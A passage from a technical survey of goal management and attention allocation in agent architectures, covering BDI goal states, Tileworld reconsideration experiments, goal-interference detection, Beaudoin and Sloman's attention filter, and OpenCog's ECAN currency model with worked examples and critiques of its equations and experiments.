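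where $\kappa$ is the context in which the goal applies, $S$ is the condition for success and $F$ the condition for failure. For the robot, these might be "the parcel is on board", "the recipient has the parcel" and "the recipient has gone home". A goal to maintain something needs more parts:

$$\text{maintain}(\kappa, C, R, P, S, F)$$

Here $C$ is the condition the agent has to keep true. If $C$ becomes false, the agent adopts the recovery goal $R$. If the agent predicts that $C$ will become false, it adopts the preventive goal $P$. One example is a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 10% or more. Its recovery goal is to charge to 30%, and its preventive goal is to charge to 60%. Since the rover needs its battery for as long as it operates, the goal of keeping the battery at 10% or more has no condition for success and never finishes.

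Each goal is always in one of five states:

| State | Goal to achieve something | Goal to maintain something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending | The agent knows about the goal but isn't working on it | The same, and the agent doesn't check the condition |
| Monitoring | Doesn't occur | The agent checks whether the condition has failed or soon will |
| Active | The agent finds a plan and carries it out | The agent pursues the recovery or preventive goal |
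| Suspended | Work has stopped and may resume later | The agent doesn't respond even if the condition fails |
| Aborting | The agent is cleaning up before it drops the goal | The same |

The agent can drop a goal from any state except Aborting, which already ends with the agent dropping the goal. Dropping is immediate and includes no clean-up, so a robot that drops its delivery goal is left with a parcel in its tray and no plan for it. If the robot aborts the goal instead, it first runs any clean-up the designer has provided, such as returning the parcel to the mail room.

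The agent repeats a cycle with four phases. It updates its beliefs and works out which goals should change state, makes those changes, finds plans for active goals that lack one, and then executes plans. No plan runs until all the state changes are made, so a low battery can stop a delivery between two steps of the delivery plan.

Suppose the robot has to keep its battery at 20% or more, and its designer has added a rule that suspends the parcel goal whenever the battery goal becomes active.

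| What happens | Parcel goal | Battery goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot starts its shift | Pending | Monitoring |
| It receives the parcel and plans to reach the lift, ride up, find the room and hand over the parcel | Active | Monitoring |
| In the lift, with 27% left, it predicts that the trip will leave it with 17% | Active | Active |
| The designer's rule takes effect | Suspended | Active |
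| The robot adopts the subgoal "charge to 90%" and drives to the charger | Suspended | Active |
| The battery reaches 90% and the robot drops the subgoal | Suspended | Monitoring |
| The robot resumes the delivery and makes a new plan | Active | Monitoring |
| It hands over the parcel | Dropped | Monitoring |

The robot needs a new plan because its circumstances have changed. When it suspended the delivery, it still had to find the room and hand over the parcel, but now it is beside a charger on the ground floor. This is why, in the formal rules, a resumed goal to achieve something starts without a plan. The robot can also drop a suspended goal without resuming it. For example, if a colleague collects the parcel from the robot while it charges, the goal's success condition is met.

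Under these rules, a temporary charger fault can make a robot drop the goal of keeping its battery charged. When an agent can't find a plan for a goal to achieve something, Harland and colleagues have it drop the goal, since keeping it might leave the agent with many suspended goals. The agent also drops a maintenance goal if the associated recovery or preventive goal fails or is dropped. So if the only charger is out of order for ten minutes, the robot drops "charge to 90%" and then "keep the battery charged". When the charger works again, the robot has no goal that would send it there. Harland and colleagues suggest that the agent might try the recovery goal if the preventive goal fails, but this wouldn't help if both need the same charger. A designer would have to add a rule that restores the battery goal.

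Harland and colleagues checked the rover example with a prototype of about 750 lines of Prolog. The rules produced the intended sequence on that example, but this is little evidence of how well an agent performs with them. The rules also don't specify how the agent decides to suspend or resume a goal. The agent records that decision as a belief, and the rules handle what follows. If nothing ever triggers the decision to resume the delivery, the parcel goal stays in the Suspended state indefinitely. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the progress of goals in intelligent agents*, developed measures of progress that could inform such decisions. For example, a designer could use one to make the robot finish any nearly complete delivery before it charges.

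### How often should an agent reconsider?

An agent wastes time if it reconsiders its intentions too often, and pursues goals that no longer make sense if it reconsiders too rarely. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for studying this trade-off, a grid in which a robot scores points by filling holes with tiles while holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust both the world and the robot. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for deciding when to think would depend on the environment.

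Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with a simpler version in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed and how long the agent took to plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available. A *bold* agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* agent reconsidered after every step.

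Suppose a move takes one unit of time, planning takes two, and the chosen hole is ten moves away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before every move and arrives after 30. But if the hole disappears after five units, the bold agent spends seven more walking to an empty square, while the cautious agent notices the next time it plans. Faster planning reduces the cautious agent's delay. If planning takes a tenth of a unit, the cautious agent arrives after 11 units and the bold one after 10.1.

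Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because their plans usually stayed valid and cautious agents wasted time checking theirs. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly, provided that planning took little time. When planning took longer, bold agents did better over a wider range of conditions, because cautious agents spent so much time planning that they reached few holes.

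Kinny and Georgeff also tried bold agents that reconsidered when particular events occurred, such as the target disappearing or a nearer hole appearing. This combination worked best. The events act as triggers, much like those in Simon's interrupt system.

Such triggers are unusually easy to choose in the Tileworld because a hole either exists or doesn't, the agent can see it, and reaching one hole is much like reaching another. The parcel robot would need triggers for different kinds of events, including a falling battery, a cancelled delivery and a stop command, and missing a stop command could be much worse than missing a hole. The experiments support event-based reconsideration as a general approach, but they don't show which events should trigger it in an office robot.

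### Goals that get in each other's way

Two active goals can undo each other's work even when the agent reconsiders at the right time. Suppose the robot has to take parcel 17 to room 412 and return a trolley to the basement. It rides to the fourth floor for the parcel goal, then switches to the trolley goal and rides down to the basement. When it switches back, the next step in the parcel plan is to find room 412, but the robot is no longer on the fourth floor. Winikoff writes in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that most agent platforms provide no support for detecting that two goals interact.

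Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, detect such conflicts by summarising what each goal requires and what it changes. The summaries come from the agent's library of plans. An effect is *definite* if it occurs however the agent achieves the goal, and *potential* if it occurs in only some of the ways. For a goal with alternative plans $p_1, \dots, p_n$, this means

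$$\text{Definite}(g) = \bigcap_{i} \text{Definite}(p_i)$$

and any other effect that one of the plans might have is potential. Returning the trolley definitely takes the robot to the basement. Charging is different if there is one charger on the ground floor and another on the fourth. Leaving the fourth floor is then only a potential effect of charging, because the robot can use the nearer charger.

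The agent uses these summaries to protect conditions that a later step needs. Between arriving on the fourth floor and handing over the parcel, the robot protects the condition "I am on the fourth floor". Before starting a step for another goal, it checks whether the step would undo a protected condition. The trolley step would, so the robot delays that step until after it hands over the parcel. The robot could charge without a conflict by choosing the fourth-floor charger.

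The same researchers, with Klaus Fischer, had used similar summaries for resources in *Avoiding Resource Conflicts in Intelligent Agents* (2002). Suppose delivering parcel 17 takes 6% of the battery by lift or 10% by ramp, and returning the trolley takes 8% or 15%, depending on the route. The two goals together need between 14% and 25%. With 12% available, the robot can't achieve both without charging, while with 30% it can achieve both by any route. With 20%, it can achieve both only if it chooses its routes carefully, so it has to track its remaining charge as it goes.

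The agent can prepare the summaries before it starts work and update them as it completes steps, so most of the computation is already done when it has to act. But the summaries can become very large, because in the worst case a goal's summary contains every condition in every plan beneath it. If each goal has two plans and each plan has two subgoals, each level has four times as many goals as the one above, so a single goal has 1,024 subgoals five levels down. Summaries grow less when many plans share the same effects. Thangarajah and Padgham (2011), in *Computationally Effective Reasoning About Goal Interactions*, argue that the approach is efficient enough to use in practice.

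The method also depends on the plan library. If a plan's description doesn't mention that the trolley blocks the lift door, the agent won't detect that conflict. A conflict check also doesn't choose between incompatible goals. It can detect that the robot lacks the charge for both jobs, but something else has to decide which one the robot should do.

### Beaudoin and Sloman's attention filter

Checking a new goal for conflicts and deliberating about whether to adopt it both take time. Luc Beaudoin and Aaron Sloman's *A Study of Motive Processing and Attention* (1993) is about which goals should get that attention. Their main example is a robot nursemaid in a nursery where babies become hungry or ill or wander towards a ditch. The robot also has to recharge itself. Many parallel processes generate goals in response to events. A slower part of the system evaluates, schedules and plans for these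 goals, but it can consider only a few at a time.

Beaudoin and Sloman describe each goal with several separate properties. *Importance* reflects the benefits of achieving the goal and the harm from failing to. *Urgency* reflects how those benefits and harms change with delay. For the parcel robot, keeping the battery charged is always important but becomes urgent only as the charge falls. Letting in a visitor who has rung the bell is urgent but may not be very important. A single number, such as 30 for charging, can't express this difference, which affects scheduling. With three hours of charge left, the robot can safely let in the visitor first.

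A goal gets the slower system's attention only if another property, its *insistence*, exceeds the threshold of the *attention filter*. Insistence is a quick, rough estimate of the goal's importance and urgency. It has to be rough because an accurate estimate would require the slower thinking that the filter protects.

The threshold can change with what the agent is doing. It might be 0.3 while the parcel robot drives along an empty corridor and 0.8 while it backs out of a crowded lift. A new parcel with an insistence of 0.4 gets attention only in the corridor, while a stop command with an insistence of 0.95 gets attention in both places. But if the quick estimate of the stop command's insistence is only 0.7, the robot at the lift never considers the command, even if it would have ranked it highly after proper thought. A designer can prevent this by letting stop commands bypass the filter.

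The filter can also let through goals that it should block. If the charger is broken and the robot can do nothing about it, a highly insistent charging goal may still get through repeatedly, and the robot has to stop each time to set it aside. Beaudoin and Sloman call this loss of control over attention a *perturbance* and use it to explain some human emotions. In grief, for example, thoughts about the dead person keep returning even when the mourner is trying to do something else.

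Beaudoin developed the design further in his 1994 thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*. He analyzed what such an agent would need but reported no experiments comparable to those in the Tileworld, so the thesis doesn't show how well a filter with a moving threshold performs compared with a simple list of triggers.

### Where do the goals and their strengths come from?

Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf criticise BDI theory and systems for lacking a framework for deciding which goals to pursue. These systems assume that an agent's goals are consistent, which leaves the programmer to prevent conflicts in an "error-prone ad-hoc manner".

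Rules that rank goals can reverse the intended order, as they do in the rover example in Harland and colleagues' paper. The rover's goals have no numeric priorities, so the rules rank them by suspending one goal when another becomes active. In the text, returning to base before dusk has priority over investigating an interesting rock. But the printed rules suspend the return when the rock goal is active, and no rule suspends the rock goal when the return is active. The mistake has no effect in the example because the rover finishes with the rock before it has to leave. The example has only four goals, and a programmer who ranks ten by comparing each pair has 45 pairs to get right.

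Pokahr and colleagues' remedy, called Easy Deliberation, lets the developer declare the relationships between goals in one place. For instance, the developer can state that charging inhibits delivery, or that the robot may pursue at most one delivery at a time. The architecture then applies these declarations whenever goals change. This reduces opportunities for error, but the developer still decides which goal inhibits which.

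Research on *goal reasoning* tries to have the agent do more of this work. In *goal-driven autonomy*, an agent compares what happens with what its plan led it to expect. If they differ, it looks for an explanation and may form a new goal. Suppose the robot expects the lift within a minute, but the lift hasn't come after five. The robot infers that the lift is broken and adopts the goal of reporting the fault, which nobody had given it. Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha applied this approach to a naval strategy simulation in 2010, but people had written the rules that connect situations to new goals and determine how urgent those goals are.

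Hinrichs and Forbus (2013), in *Beyond the Rational Player*, describe an agent that derives goals from a model it has learned. The agent, which they regard as a kind of BDI architecture, plays Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. It watches an instructor play and records which quantities affect which others. If it learns that more food from a city's land increases the city's food supply, the goal of maximising the supply gives it the subgoal of maximising food from the land. Working down from the goals for winning, it builds a network of subgoals that it can keep from one game to the next. Looking up a stored subgoal is 36 to 250 times faster than working it out again.

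To choose what a unit should do, the agent searches this network from the top and takes the highest goal that the unit can directly work on, so a goal's place in the network acts as its priority. The agent needs a method like this because the player has 72 legal actions on the first turn and typically more than 300 after 150 turns. The agent can also justify an action by tracing it up to the goals for winning.

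The agent also infers which goals compete. For instance, two quantities that are percentages of the same total must trade off, as when a government divides its tax revenue. Hinrichs and Forbus distinguish trade-offs that call for a sudden switch from those that allow a gradual shift, and trade-offs that affect every city from those that affect only some. But their working version of the agent didn't use this information to balance goals. They left that to a more advanced version, still under development, which would learn strategies from demonstrations and instruction.

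These systems explain where many subgoals come from, but people still supply the goals at the top. This is easier in Freeciv than in an office, because Freeciv's rules define winning, and the agent can in principle judge a balance between food and science by whether it helps to win. The parcel robot has no overall score to determine how much delivery should count against charging or obeying a stop command. CLARION derives the strengths of its goals from drives, but its designers have to choose the drives and the constants in the drive equations, just as the robot's designers chose 60, 30 and 10.

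## How does a currency of attention work?

Fixed strengths like 60, 30 and 10 require a designer to foresee how much attention each goal will need. In OpenCog, an open-source project that Ben Goertzel started to build artificial general intelligence, an item's strength is instead the amount of artificial currency assigned to it, which changes as the agent uses its knowledge. OpenCog's developers call this scheme ECAN, and Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues set out its equations in *Economic Attention Networks* (2009).

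OpenCog stores knowledge as a network of nodes and links, both called *Atoms*. In the parcel robot's network, "Room 412" might be a node with a link to "fourth floor". Goals are nodes too, so "deliver parcels" competes for attention with every room number and door code in the network, as well as with the robot's other goals.

Each Atom holds two separate currencies. According to *Patterns of Cognition* (2021), short-term importance (STI) guides which Atoms get processing power, and long-term importance (LTI) guides which Atoms stay in the computer's memory. The code for a door that a robot opens once a month should have little STI most of the time but a lot of LTI. The robot neglects a goal that runs short of STI, and a "forgetting" process may delete one that runs short of LTI.

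Programs called MindAgents do the system's work, taking turns on the processor. One might draw logical inferences, and another might learn new procedures. The server that schedules them also acts as a central bank. When an Atom is useful to a MindAgent, the MindAgent sends it a *stimulus*, and the bank pays the Atom some STI and LTI. The bank also collects rent from Atoms. *Economic Attention Allocation*, a design document by ferrouswheel, one of the developers, has MindAgents earn wages and pay rent as well.

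Atoms whose STI exceeds a threshold form the *attentional focus*, which serves as OpenCog's working memory. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), all the system's cognitive processes take STI into account when choosing which Atoms to work on.

### How currency spreads

Currency moves between Atoms along *Hebbian links*, which are meant to record which Atoms tend to be important at the same time. The weight of a link from Atom A to Atom B represents the probability that B is in the attentional focus if A is. An *inverse* Hebbian link represents the probability that B is not in the focus if A is, and its weight is negative in the equations.

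Ikle’ and colleagues describe two versions of ECAN. In the main one, Variant 1, the system updates the weights by first scaling each Atom's STI, $s_i$:

$$\text{norm}_i = \begin{cases} s_i / \text{recentMaxSTI} & \text{if } s_i \ge 0 \\ s_i / \text{recentMinSTI} & \text{if } s_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

It multiplies the scaled values of two Atoms to get their *conjunction*, and uses this to update the weight $c_{ij}$ of the link between them:

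$$\text{conj} = \text{norm}_i \times \text{norm}_j, \qquad c_{ij}' = \text{ConjDecay} \cdot \text{conj} + (1 - \text{conj})\, c_{ij}$$

The designer chooses the parameter ConjDecay. A positive new weight applies in both directions, while a negative one applies only from $i$ to $j$.

Suppose the delivery goal has 60 units of STI, the highest recent value, and the charging goal has 30. Their scaled values are 1 and 0.5, so their conjunction is 0.5. If ConjDecay is 0.8 and the link between them has a weight of 0.2, the new weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Another update with the same STI values raises it to 0.65, and further updates bring it closer to 0.8. The stop goal has 10 units, so its conjunction with delivery is only 0.17, but the weight of their link also approaches 0.8, more slowly. In the long run, the weight is therefore a poorer measure of how strongly two Atoms go together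 than its description as a probability suggests.

The printed rule also seems to have a sign error for Atoms with negative STI. It divides their STI by the lowest recent STI, which is also negative, so the result is positive. The rule would therefore strengthen the link between an Atom with high STI and one with negative STI, although the purpose of inverse links suggests it should weaken that link.

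The weights determine how Atoms share their STI. Let $d_{ij}$ be the share of Atom $j$'s holding that goes to Atom $i$. A positive weight $c_{ij}$ becomes the share $d_{ij}$, and a negative one becomes a positive share in the opposite direction, $d_{ji} = -c_{ij}$. A parameter called MaxSpread limits how much an Atom can give away in one cycle. If the shares leaving Atom $j$ add up to more than MaxSpread, the system shrinks them in proportion:

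$$d_{ij} \leftarrow d_{ij} \times \frac{\text{MaxSpread}}{\sum_i d_{ij}} \quad (i \ne j), \qquad d_{jj} = 1 - \text{MaxSpread}$$

Otherwise, Atom $j$ keeps whatever it doesn't give away, so $d_{jj} = 1 - \sum_{i \ne j} d_{ij}$. Either way, the shares of each Atom's holding add up to 1.

Suppose MaxSpread is 0.4, the three goals have equally strong links to each other, and only Atoms in the attentional focus spread their currency. If the threshold for the focus is 40 units, only delivery starts in the focus. Delivery spreads 40% of its 60 units, which is 24, so the other two goals get 12 each.

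| | Deliver parcels | Keep the battery charged | Obey the stop command | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| After one cycle | 36 | 42 | 22 | 100 |
| After two | 44.4 | 25.2 | 30.4 | 100 |
| After three | 26.6 | 34.1 | 39.3 | 100 |

The total stays at 100, but after one cycle charging has overtaken delivery and replaced it in the focus, even though the robot's battery and parcels haven't changed. After two cycles delivery is back in front. After three, the stop command is ahead, and the spreading stops because no goal has more than 40 units. The original ranking has disappeared because spreading only redistributes currency according to past associations. New information about which Atoms are useful now has to come from wages.

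(These figures apply the shares to the goals' actual holdings. In the typeset formula, the system first scales the holdings so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, then applies the shares and converts the result back. The robot's holdings become 1, 0.4 and 0, then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and finally 40, 40 and 20. Delivery spreads only 40% of the 50 units by which it exceeds the poorest goal. The total is still 100, but the first cycle ends in a tie. Ikle’ and colleagues' prose doesn't match this formula, since it describes the vector of holdings as the total STI times a set of probabilities, which fits the version in the table.)

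As an alternative to the fixed threshold, the system can decide at random whether an Atom spreads. The probability is

$$g(s_i) = \frac{\tanh\big(\text{shape} \times (s_i - \text{FocusBoundary})\big) + 1}{2}$$

where FocusBoundary is the holding at which the probability is one half, and shape determines how sharply the probability rises around it. With a boundary of 40 and a shape of 0.1, delivery spreads with a probability of 98% when it has 60 units, charging with 12% when it has 30, and the stop command with 0.2% when it has 10.

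### Wages, rent and tax

Each cycle of Variant 1 begins with wages and rent, which change every Atom's STI to

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i - \text{rent}_i + \text{wages}_i$$

The rent for an Atom with positive STI is

$$\text{rent}_i = \text{Rent} \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{20\, s_i}{\text{recentMaxSTI}}\right)$$

and Atoms with no STI, or in debt, pay nothing. "Rent" is a rate that applies to all Atoms. An Atom also pays nothing if it has at most a twentieth of the highest recent holding. Because of the logarithm, richer Atoms pay more, but a smaller part of what they have. If the rate is 2, the highest recent holding is 60 and the logarithm is natural, an Atom with 60 units pays 3, or 5% of its holding, and one with 10 units pays 1.2, or 12%.

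Ikle’ and colleagues state the rule for wages in terms of a memory test, in which the system has to recall a stored pattern from a *cue* that consists of some of the Atoms. If the cue contains $k$ of the network's $n$ Atoms, then

$$\text{wages}_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{Wage} \times \text{Stimulus}}{k} & \text{if Atom } i \text{ is in the cue} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{Wage} \times \text{Stimulus}}{n - k} & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

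So the Atoms in the cue divide one sum, and all the others divide an equal sum. This favours the cue as long as it contains fewer than half of the Atoms. If the cue contains 20 of 10,000 Atoms, each of them earns 499 times as much as an Atom outside it. If it contains two of three, the Atom outside earns twice as much as each Atom inside. Ikle' and colleagues write that more important Atoms earn higher wages, but in this formula wages depend only on the cue, so any such connection must arise indirectly, as the Atoms in the cue grow richer.

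Suppose a new parcel arrives after the first round of spreading. The cue contains only the delivery goal, and each of the two sums is 3.5 units.

| Goal | STI | Rent | Wages | New STI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver parcels | 36 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 37.0 |
| Keep the battery charged | 42 | 2.6 | 1.75 | 41.1 |
| Obey the stop command | 22 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 21.8 |
| Total | 100 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 99.9 |

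The missing 0.1 units are in the bank. If wages stay the same and no currency spreads, delivery regains the lead in the fourth round.

Paying Atoms for being useful works poorly for goals that matter a great deal but only rarely. The robot may go for months without needing the stop command. If the stop goal received nothing from the bank or other Atoms during that time, rent would reduce its original 10 units to less than 4 within eight cycles. Its balance would then level off near 3, where the rent stops. A designer who wants the robot to respond promptly to the stop button therefore can't rely on the currency the stop goal has earned.

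The bank tries to keep the amount of currency that the Atoms hold within a target range. One instrument is the rent rate, which Variant 1 sets with

$$\text{Rent} = \frac{\text{recent stimulus} \times \text{Wage}}{\text{recent size of the attentional focus}}$$

The rent calculation divides recent wages among the Atoms in the focus. But Atoms outside the focus also pay rent if they hold more than a twentieth of the recent maximum, so total rent doesn't have to match total wages.

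The other instrument is a tax, which takes $x/n$ from each of the $n$ Atoms when their total is $x$ units above the centre of the target range. If the total for the robot's three goals is 9 units too high, each goal loses 3. Delivery drops from 60 to 57, a 5% loss, while the stop command drops from 10 to 7, a 30% loss. LTI has its own wages and rent, with analogous equations. The system also removes a fixed percentage of links, choosing those with the lowest LTI.

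### What conservation changes

In most models of spreading activation, an item can activate its neighbours without losing any of its own activation. If delivery kept its 60 units and sent 12 to each of the other goals, the three goals would have 60, 42 and 22. Delivery would still lead, and the total would have risen to 124. Such a system needs decay or a cap, like the one in 3CAPS, to stop activation from growing. ECAN instead keeps the total across the Atoms and the bank constant.

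A fixed total makes an Atom's holding easier to interpret. If the Atoms have 100 units between them and none is in debt, 10 units are always a tenth of the currency. Conservation also limits how many Atoms can be in the attentional focus at once. With 100 units and a threshold of 40, the focus can hold at most two Atoms. But conservation doesn't protect any particular goal. If the robot learns a thousand new facts and these Atoms start earning wages, their currency comes from the bank or from existing Atoms, including the stop goal.

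Ikle’ and colleagues allow the controller to create or remove currency in "unusual instances", but they give no rule for when it should. Changing every holding by the same proportion preserves the ranking, but the threshold for the focus stays fixed. With a threshold of 40, doubling holdings of 36, 42 and 22 to 72, 84 and 44 puts all three goals in the focus, where only charging was before. Halving the original holdings leaves the focus empty. If the controller gives new units to only some of the Atoms, it also changes the Atoms' shares of the total.

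*Patterns of Cognition* treats each transfer of STI in ECAN as an action in a sequence of decisions. Dynamic programming could in principle find the best sequence, but it would take far too much computation, so the developers settled for spreading, a crude approximation that needs much less. Nobody has shown how close ECAN's transfers come to the best ones.

### Does the network settle down?

Ikle’ and colleagues tested ECAN as an associative memory, a system that recalls a whole pattern from an incomplete or distorted version of it. To recall a pattern, the system must settle into a stable state that corresponds to it. They state a theorem that with suitable settings of the random spreading rule, "the ECAN dynamics converge to an attracting fixed point", but their proof shows much less.

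It follows a single holding $s$ through two functions. The first, $f$, adds wages and subtracts rent. Below a twentieth of the recent maximum the rent is zero, so $f(s) = s + \text{constant}$. Above that, and with a rent rate of 1,

$$f(s) = s - \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{20\, s}{\text{recentMaxSTI}} + \text{constant}$$

The second function, $g$, is the probability that the Atom spreads its currency. The proof then applies the combined function $g(f(s))$ over and over.

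If the slope of a function is always below some number smaller than 1, applying it brings any two starting points closer together. By the contraction mapping theorem, repeated application then leads to a single fixed point, provided that the function's values stay within the interval on which it is defined. The slope of $g$ is at most half the shape parameter. The slope of $f$ is 1 where there is no rent and $1 - 1/(2s)$ where there is. (The paper gives $1 - 1/s$, an error that doesn't affect the conclusion as long as holdings that are charged rent are at least one unit.) A shape parameter between 0 and 2 is therefore enough to keep the combined slope below 1. The paper's condition on the shape parameter is equivalent to this when the highest recent holding is above 20.

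The proof uses $g(f(s))$ as the Atom's next holding, but it is a probability. If delivery has 60 units, the boundary is 40 and the shape is 0.1, then $g$ gives 0.98, ignoring wages and rent. In ECAN, delivery will therefore almost certainly spread some of its currency. In the proof, 0.98 becomes the new value of $s$, as if delivery had just lost 59 units. According to the proof, the combined function also maps the interval from the lowest to the highest recent holding into itself. For the robot, that interval runs from 10 to 60, so it can't contain a probability.

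Even without this problem, a function of one variable can't represent Atoms that transfer units to each other. The proof leaves out the changing Hebbian weights and the matrix of shares $d_{ij}$, through which one Atom's loss becomes another's gain. These transfers can keep holdings from settling. Suppose two linked Atoms hold 62.5 and 37.5 units, the threshold is 50, and whichever Atom is in the focus gives 40% of its actual holding to the other. The first gives away 25 units, which leaves it with 37.5 and the other with 62.5. The second gives 25 units back in the next cycle, and without wages or rent this repeats forever. The example uses the threshold rule, while the theorem is about the random one. Under the random rule, however, holdings jump whenever an Atom spreads, so it isn't clear in what sense they would converge. For the full network, the theorem doesn't establish whether the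 holdings settle, how long that would take, or whether the resulting state would be the right memory.

Variant 2 of ECAN is designed to make the network settle. For each Atom, the system adds up what comes in during a cycle (IN) and what goes out (OUT). The average difference between the two, over all Atoms, is

$$\text{AVDIFF} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i |\text{IN}_i - \text{OUT}_i|$$

When AVDIFF is zero, every Atom's holdings stay the same. The design is meant to make AVDIFF a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that keeps falling as a system runs and so shows that the system is approaching a resting state.

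Rent and wages can raise AVDIFF, so the system makes a correction after each. After collecting rent, it works out how much the rent has raised AVDIFF and pays out slightly more than that as *welfare*, in proportion to each Atom's deficit. Suppose delivery takes in 10 units and pays out 6, charging takes in 2 and pays out 5, and the stop command takes in 1 and pays out 2. The differences are 4, 3 and 1, so AVDIFF, their average, is 2.67. Distributing 2 units of welfare gives charging 1.5 and the stop command 0.5, which reduces AVDIFF to 2. After paying wages, the system does the reverse and taxes Atoms in proportion to their surplus. If there aren't enough deficits or surpluses to absorb the correction, it can cut rent or wages.

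Spreading follows a different procedure, in which Atoms take turns and none spreads twice in a round. If AVDIFF has risen since the round began, the system picks a random Atom whose spreading would lower it. If AVDIFF has fallen, the system picks one whose spreading would raise it. This allows a lot of currency to move while AVDIFF stays roughly constant, and the extra welfare and tax then lower AVDIFF.

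Ikle’ and colleagues outline this argument but leave the detailed proof to a later publication. They also point out that convergence isn't always desirable, and that setting the two extra amounts to zero removes the pressure towards it. Convergence suits a memory, where the resting state is the answer to the cue, but it would leave the robot's charging goal with the same holding at 10% battery as at 90%, unless a new stimulus disturbed the balance.

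### What experiments show

In the 2009 tests, Ikle’ and colleagues stored patterns in an ECAN by stimulating groups of Atoms and measured how many it could later recall accurately. They compared it with a Hopfield network, a standard neural-network model of associative memory, with the same number of nodes and links. They report that the two had generally comparable capacities, but only when they tuned ECAN so that each memory fitted into the attentional focus. They give no numbers, so readers can't tell how close the capacities were or how much tuning ECAN needed. The tests also provide little evidence about goals, since recalling a pattern doesn't require the system to divide its time between competing tasks.

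Iklé and Goertzel (2011), in *Nonlinear-Dynamical Attention Allocation via Information Geometry*, replaced ECAN's Hebbian-style learning of link weights with a version of the "natural gradient", which accounts for how much each change in the weights affects the network's behaviour. On small examples, they found a "dramatic improvement" in attention allocation over earlier versions of ECAN. They had not yet applied the method to networks as large as OpenCog's.

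Later work tested whether ECAN helps OpenCog reason. OpenCog's inference system, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), has many possible inferences at each step and can use STI to choose among them. Ikle’ and colleagues proposed a loop in which PLN picks an inference step with probability proportional to the STI of the Atoms involved, then rewards those Atoms according to how useful the step was. ECAN would then spread the reward to related Atoms before PLN picks the next step. If the robot has just learned that the lift is out of order, "ramp" may gain STI through its link to "lift", making PLN more likely to reason about ramps.

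Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, tried this on two standard problems. The first is to estimate how likely each person in a small group is to get cancer, given who smokes and who is friends with whom. The second is to sort research papers into categories based on their authors and citations, and its full version has about 430,000 pieces of evidence. On the smoking problem, PLN's answers were reasonably similar to those of Markov Logic Networks, an established method that attaches weights to logical rules. Edward's probability of cancer, for example, was 0.62 with PLN and 0.75 with Markov Logic Networks. But ECAN offered "little added value" on either problem. Harrigan and colleagues suggested that the problems contained too little irrelevant information for guiding attention to help.

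Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation*, followed up by adding irrelevant people to the smoking problem. Each additional smoker came with five random associates. PLN chose where to start each inference by *tournament selection*, which compares a few Atoms and takes the one with the most STI. Whenever PLN reached a conclusion, the system measured how far the conclusion's probability differed from what would be typical and increased the Atom's STI accordingly. "Bob smokes" is surprising if Bob is much more likely to smoke than the average person the system knows about. The surprise score was $J \times 10^J$, where $J$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A conclusion with a $J$ of 0.5 scores more than twelve times as high as one with a $J$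 of 0.1.

With ECAN, the number of cycles PLN needed to reach the correct conclusions about four people, averaged over 100 runs, varied somewhat erratically but stayed within about the same range as the number of irrelevant people grew. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach the conclusions at all once there was an appreciable number of irrelevant people.

This is the best evidence that ECAN can direct processing usefully, but the only baseline was PLN with no guidance. Goertzel and colleagues combined a score for surprise, a preference for high-STI Atoms and the currency system, and any one of these could have produced much of the benefit. A more informative comparison would give PLN the same surprise scores and let it work directly on the highest-scoring Atoms, with no wages, rent or spreading. A test on a harder problem would also help, since Goertzel and colleagues call this one a "toy" example.

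They also had to change ECAN to get these results. The attentional focus sometimes grew so large that irrelevant Atoms slowed PLN down, so they limited it to 30 Atoms. OpenCog had also let rent and wages drift apart until the bank's reserves were far from their starting value, which seemed to make the system erratic. They adjusted the rent every cycle to keep it in balance with wages. Conserving the total amount of currency hadn't been enough to keep the focus small or the economy stable.

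Tournament selection also changes how often a goal with a given amount of currency is chosen. Suppose the robot's delivery goal has 36 units of STI, charging has 42, and the stop command has 22. If the robot chooses goals in proportion to their STI, the stop command gets 22% of the choices. If it picks two of the three goals at random and works on the one with more STI, charging gets two thirds of the choices, delivery gets one third, and the stop command gets none.

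Misgana Belachew and colleagues (2018) moved from logic problems to language in *Shifting and Drifting Attention while Reading*, a case study in the journal *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures* of how OpenCog's attention changes as it reads. Such a study can show whether the system's focus keeps up with changes of subject. To show that the system needs a currency to do this, researchers would have to compare it with one that uses a simpler rule, such as favouring whatever the text has mentioned most recently.

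### ECAN in OpenCog Hyperon

By 2024, OpenCog listed its original attention component as no longer maintained. "Proxy Nodes", which route data, had replaced the attention bank. Development of ECAN has since moved to Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog with its own programming language, MeTTa. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), an overview of the new system, lists ECAN among the methods that the developers planned to integrate deeply.

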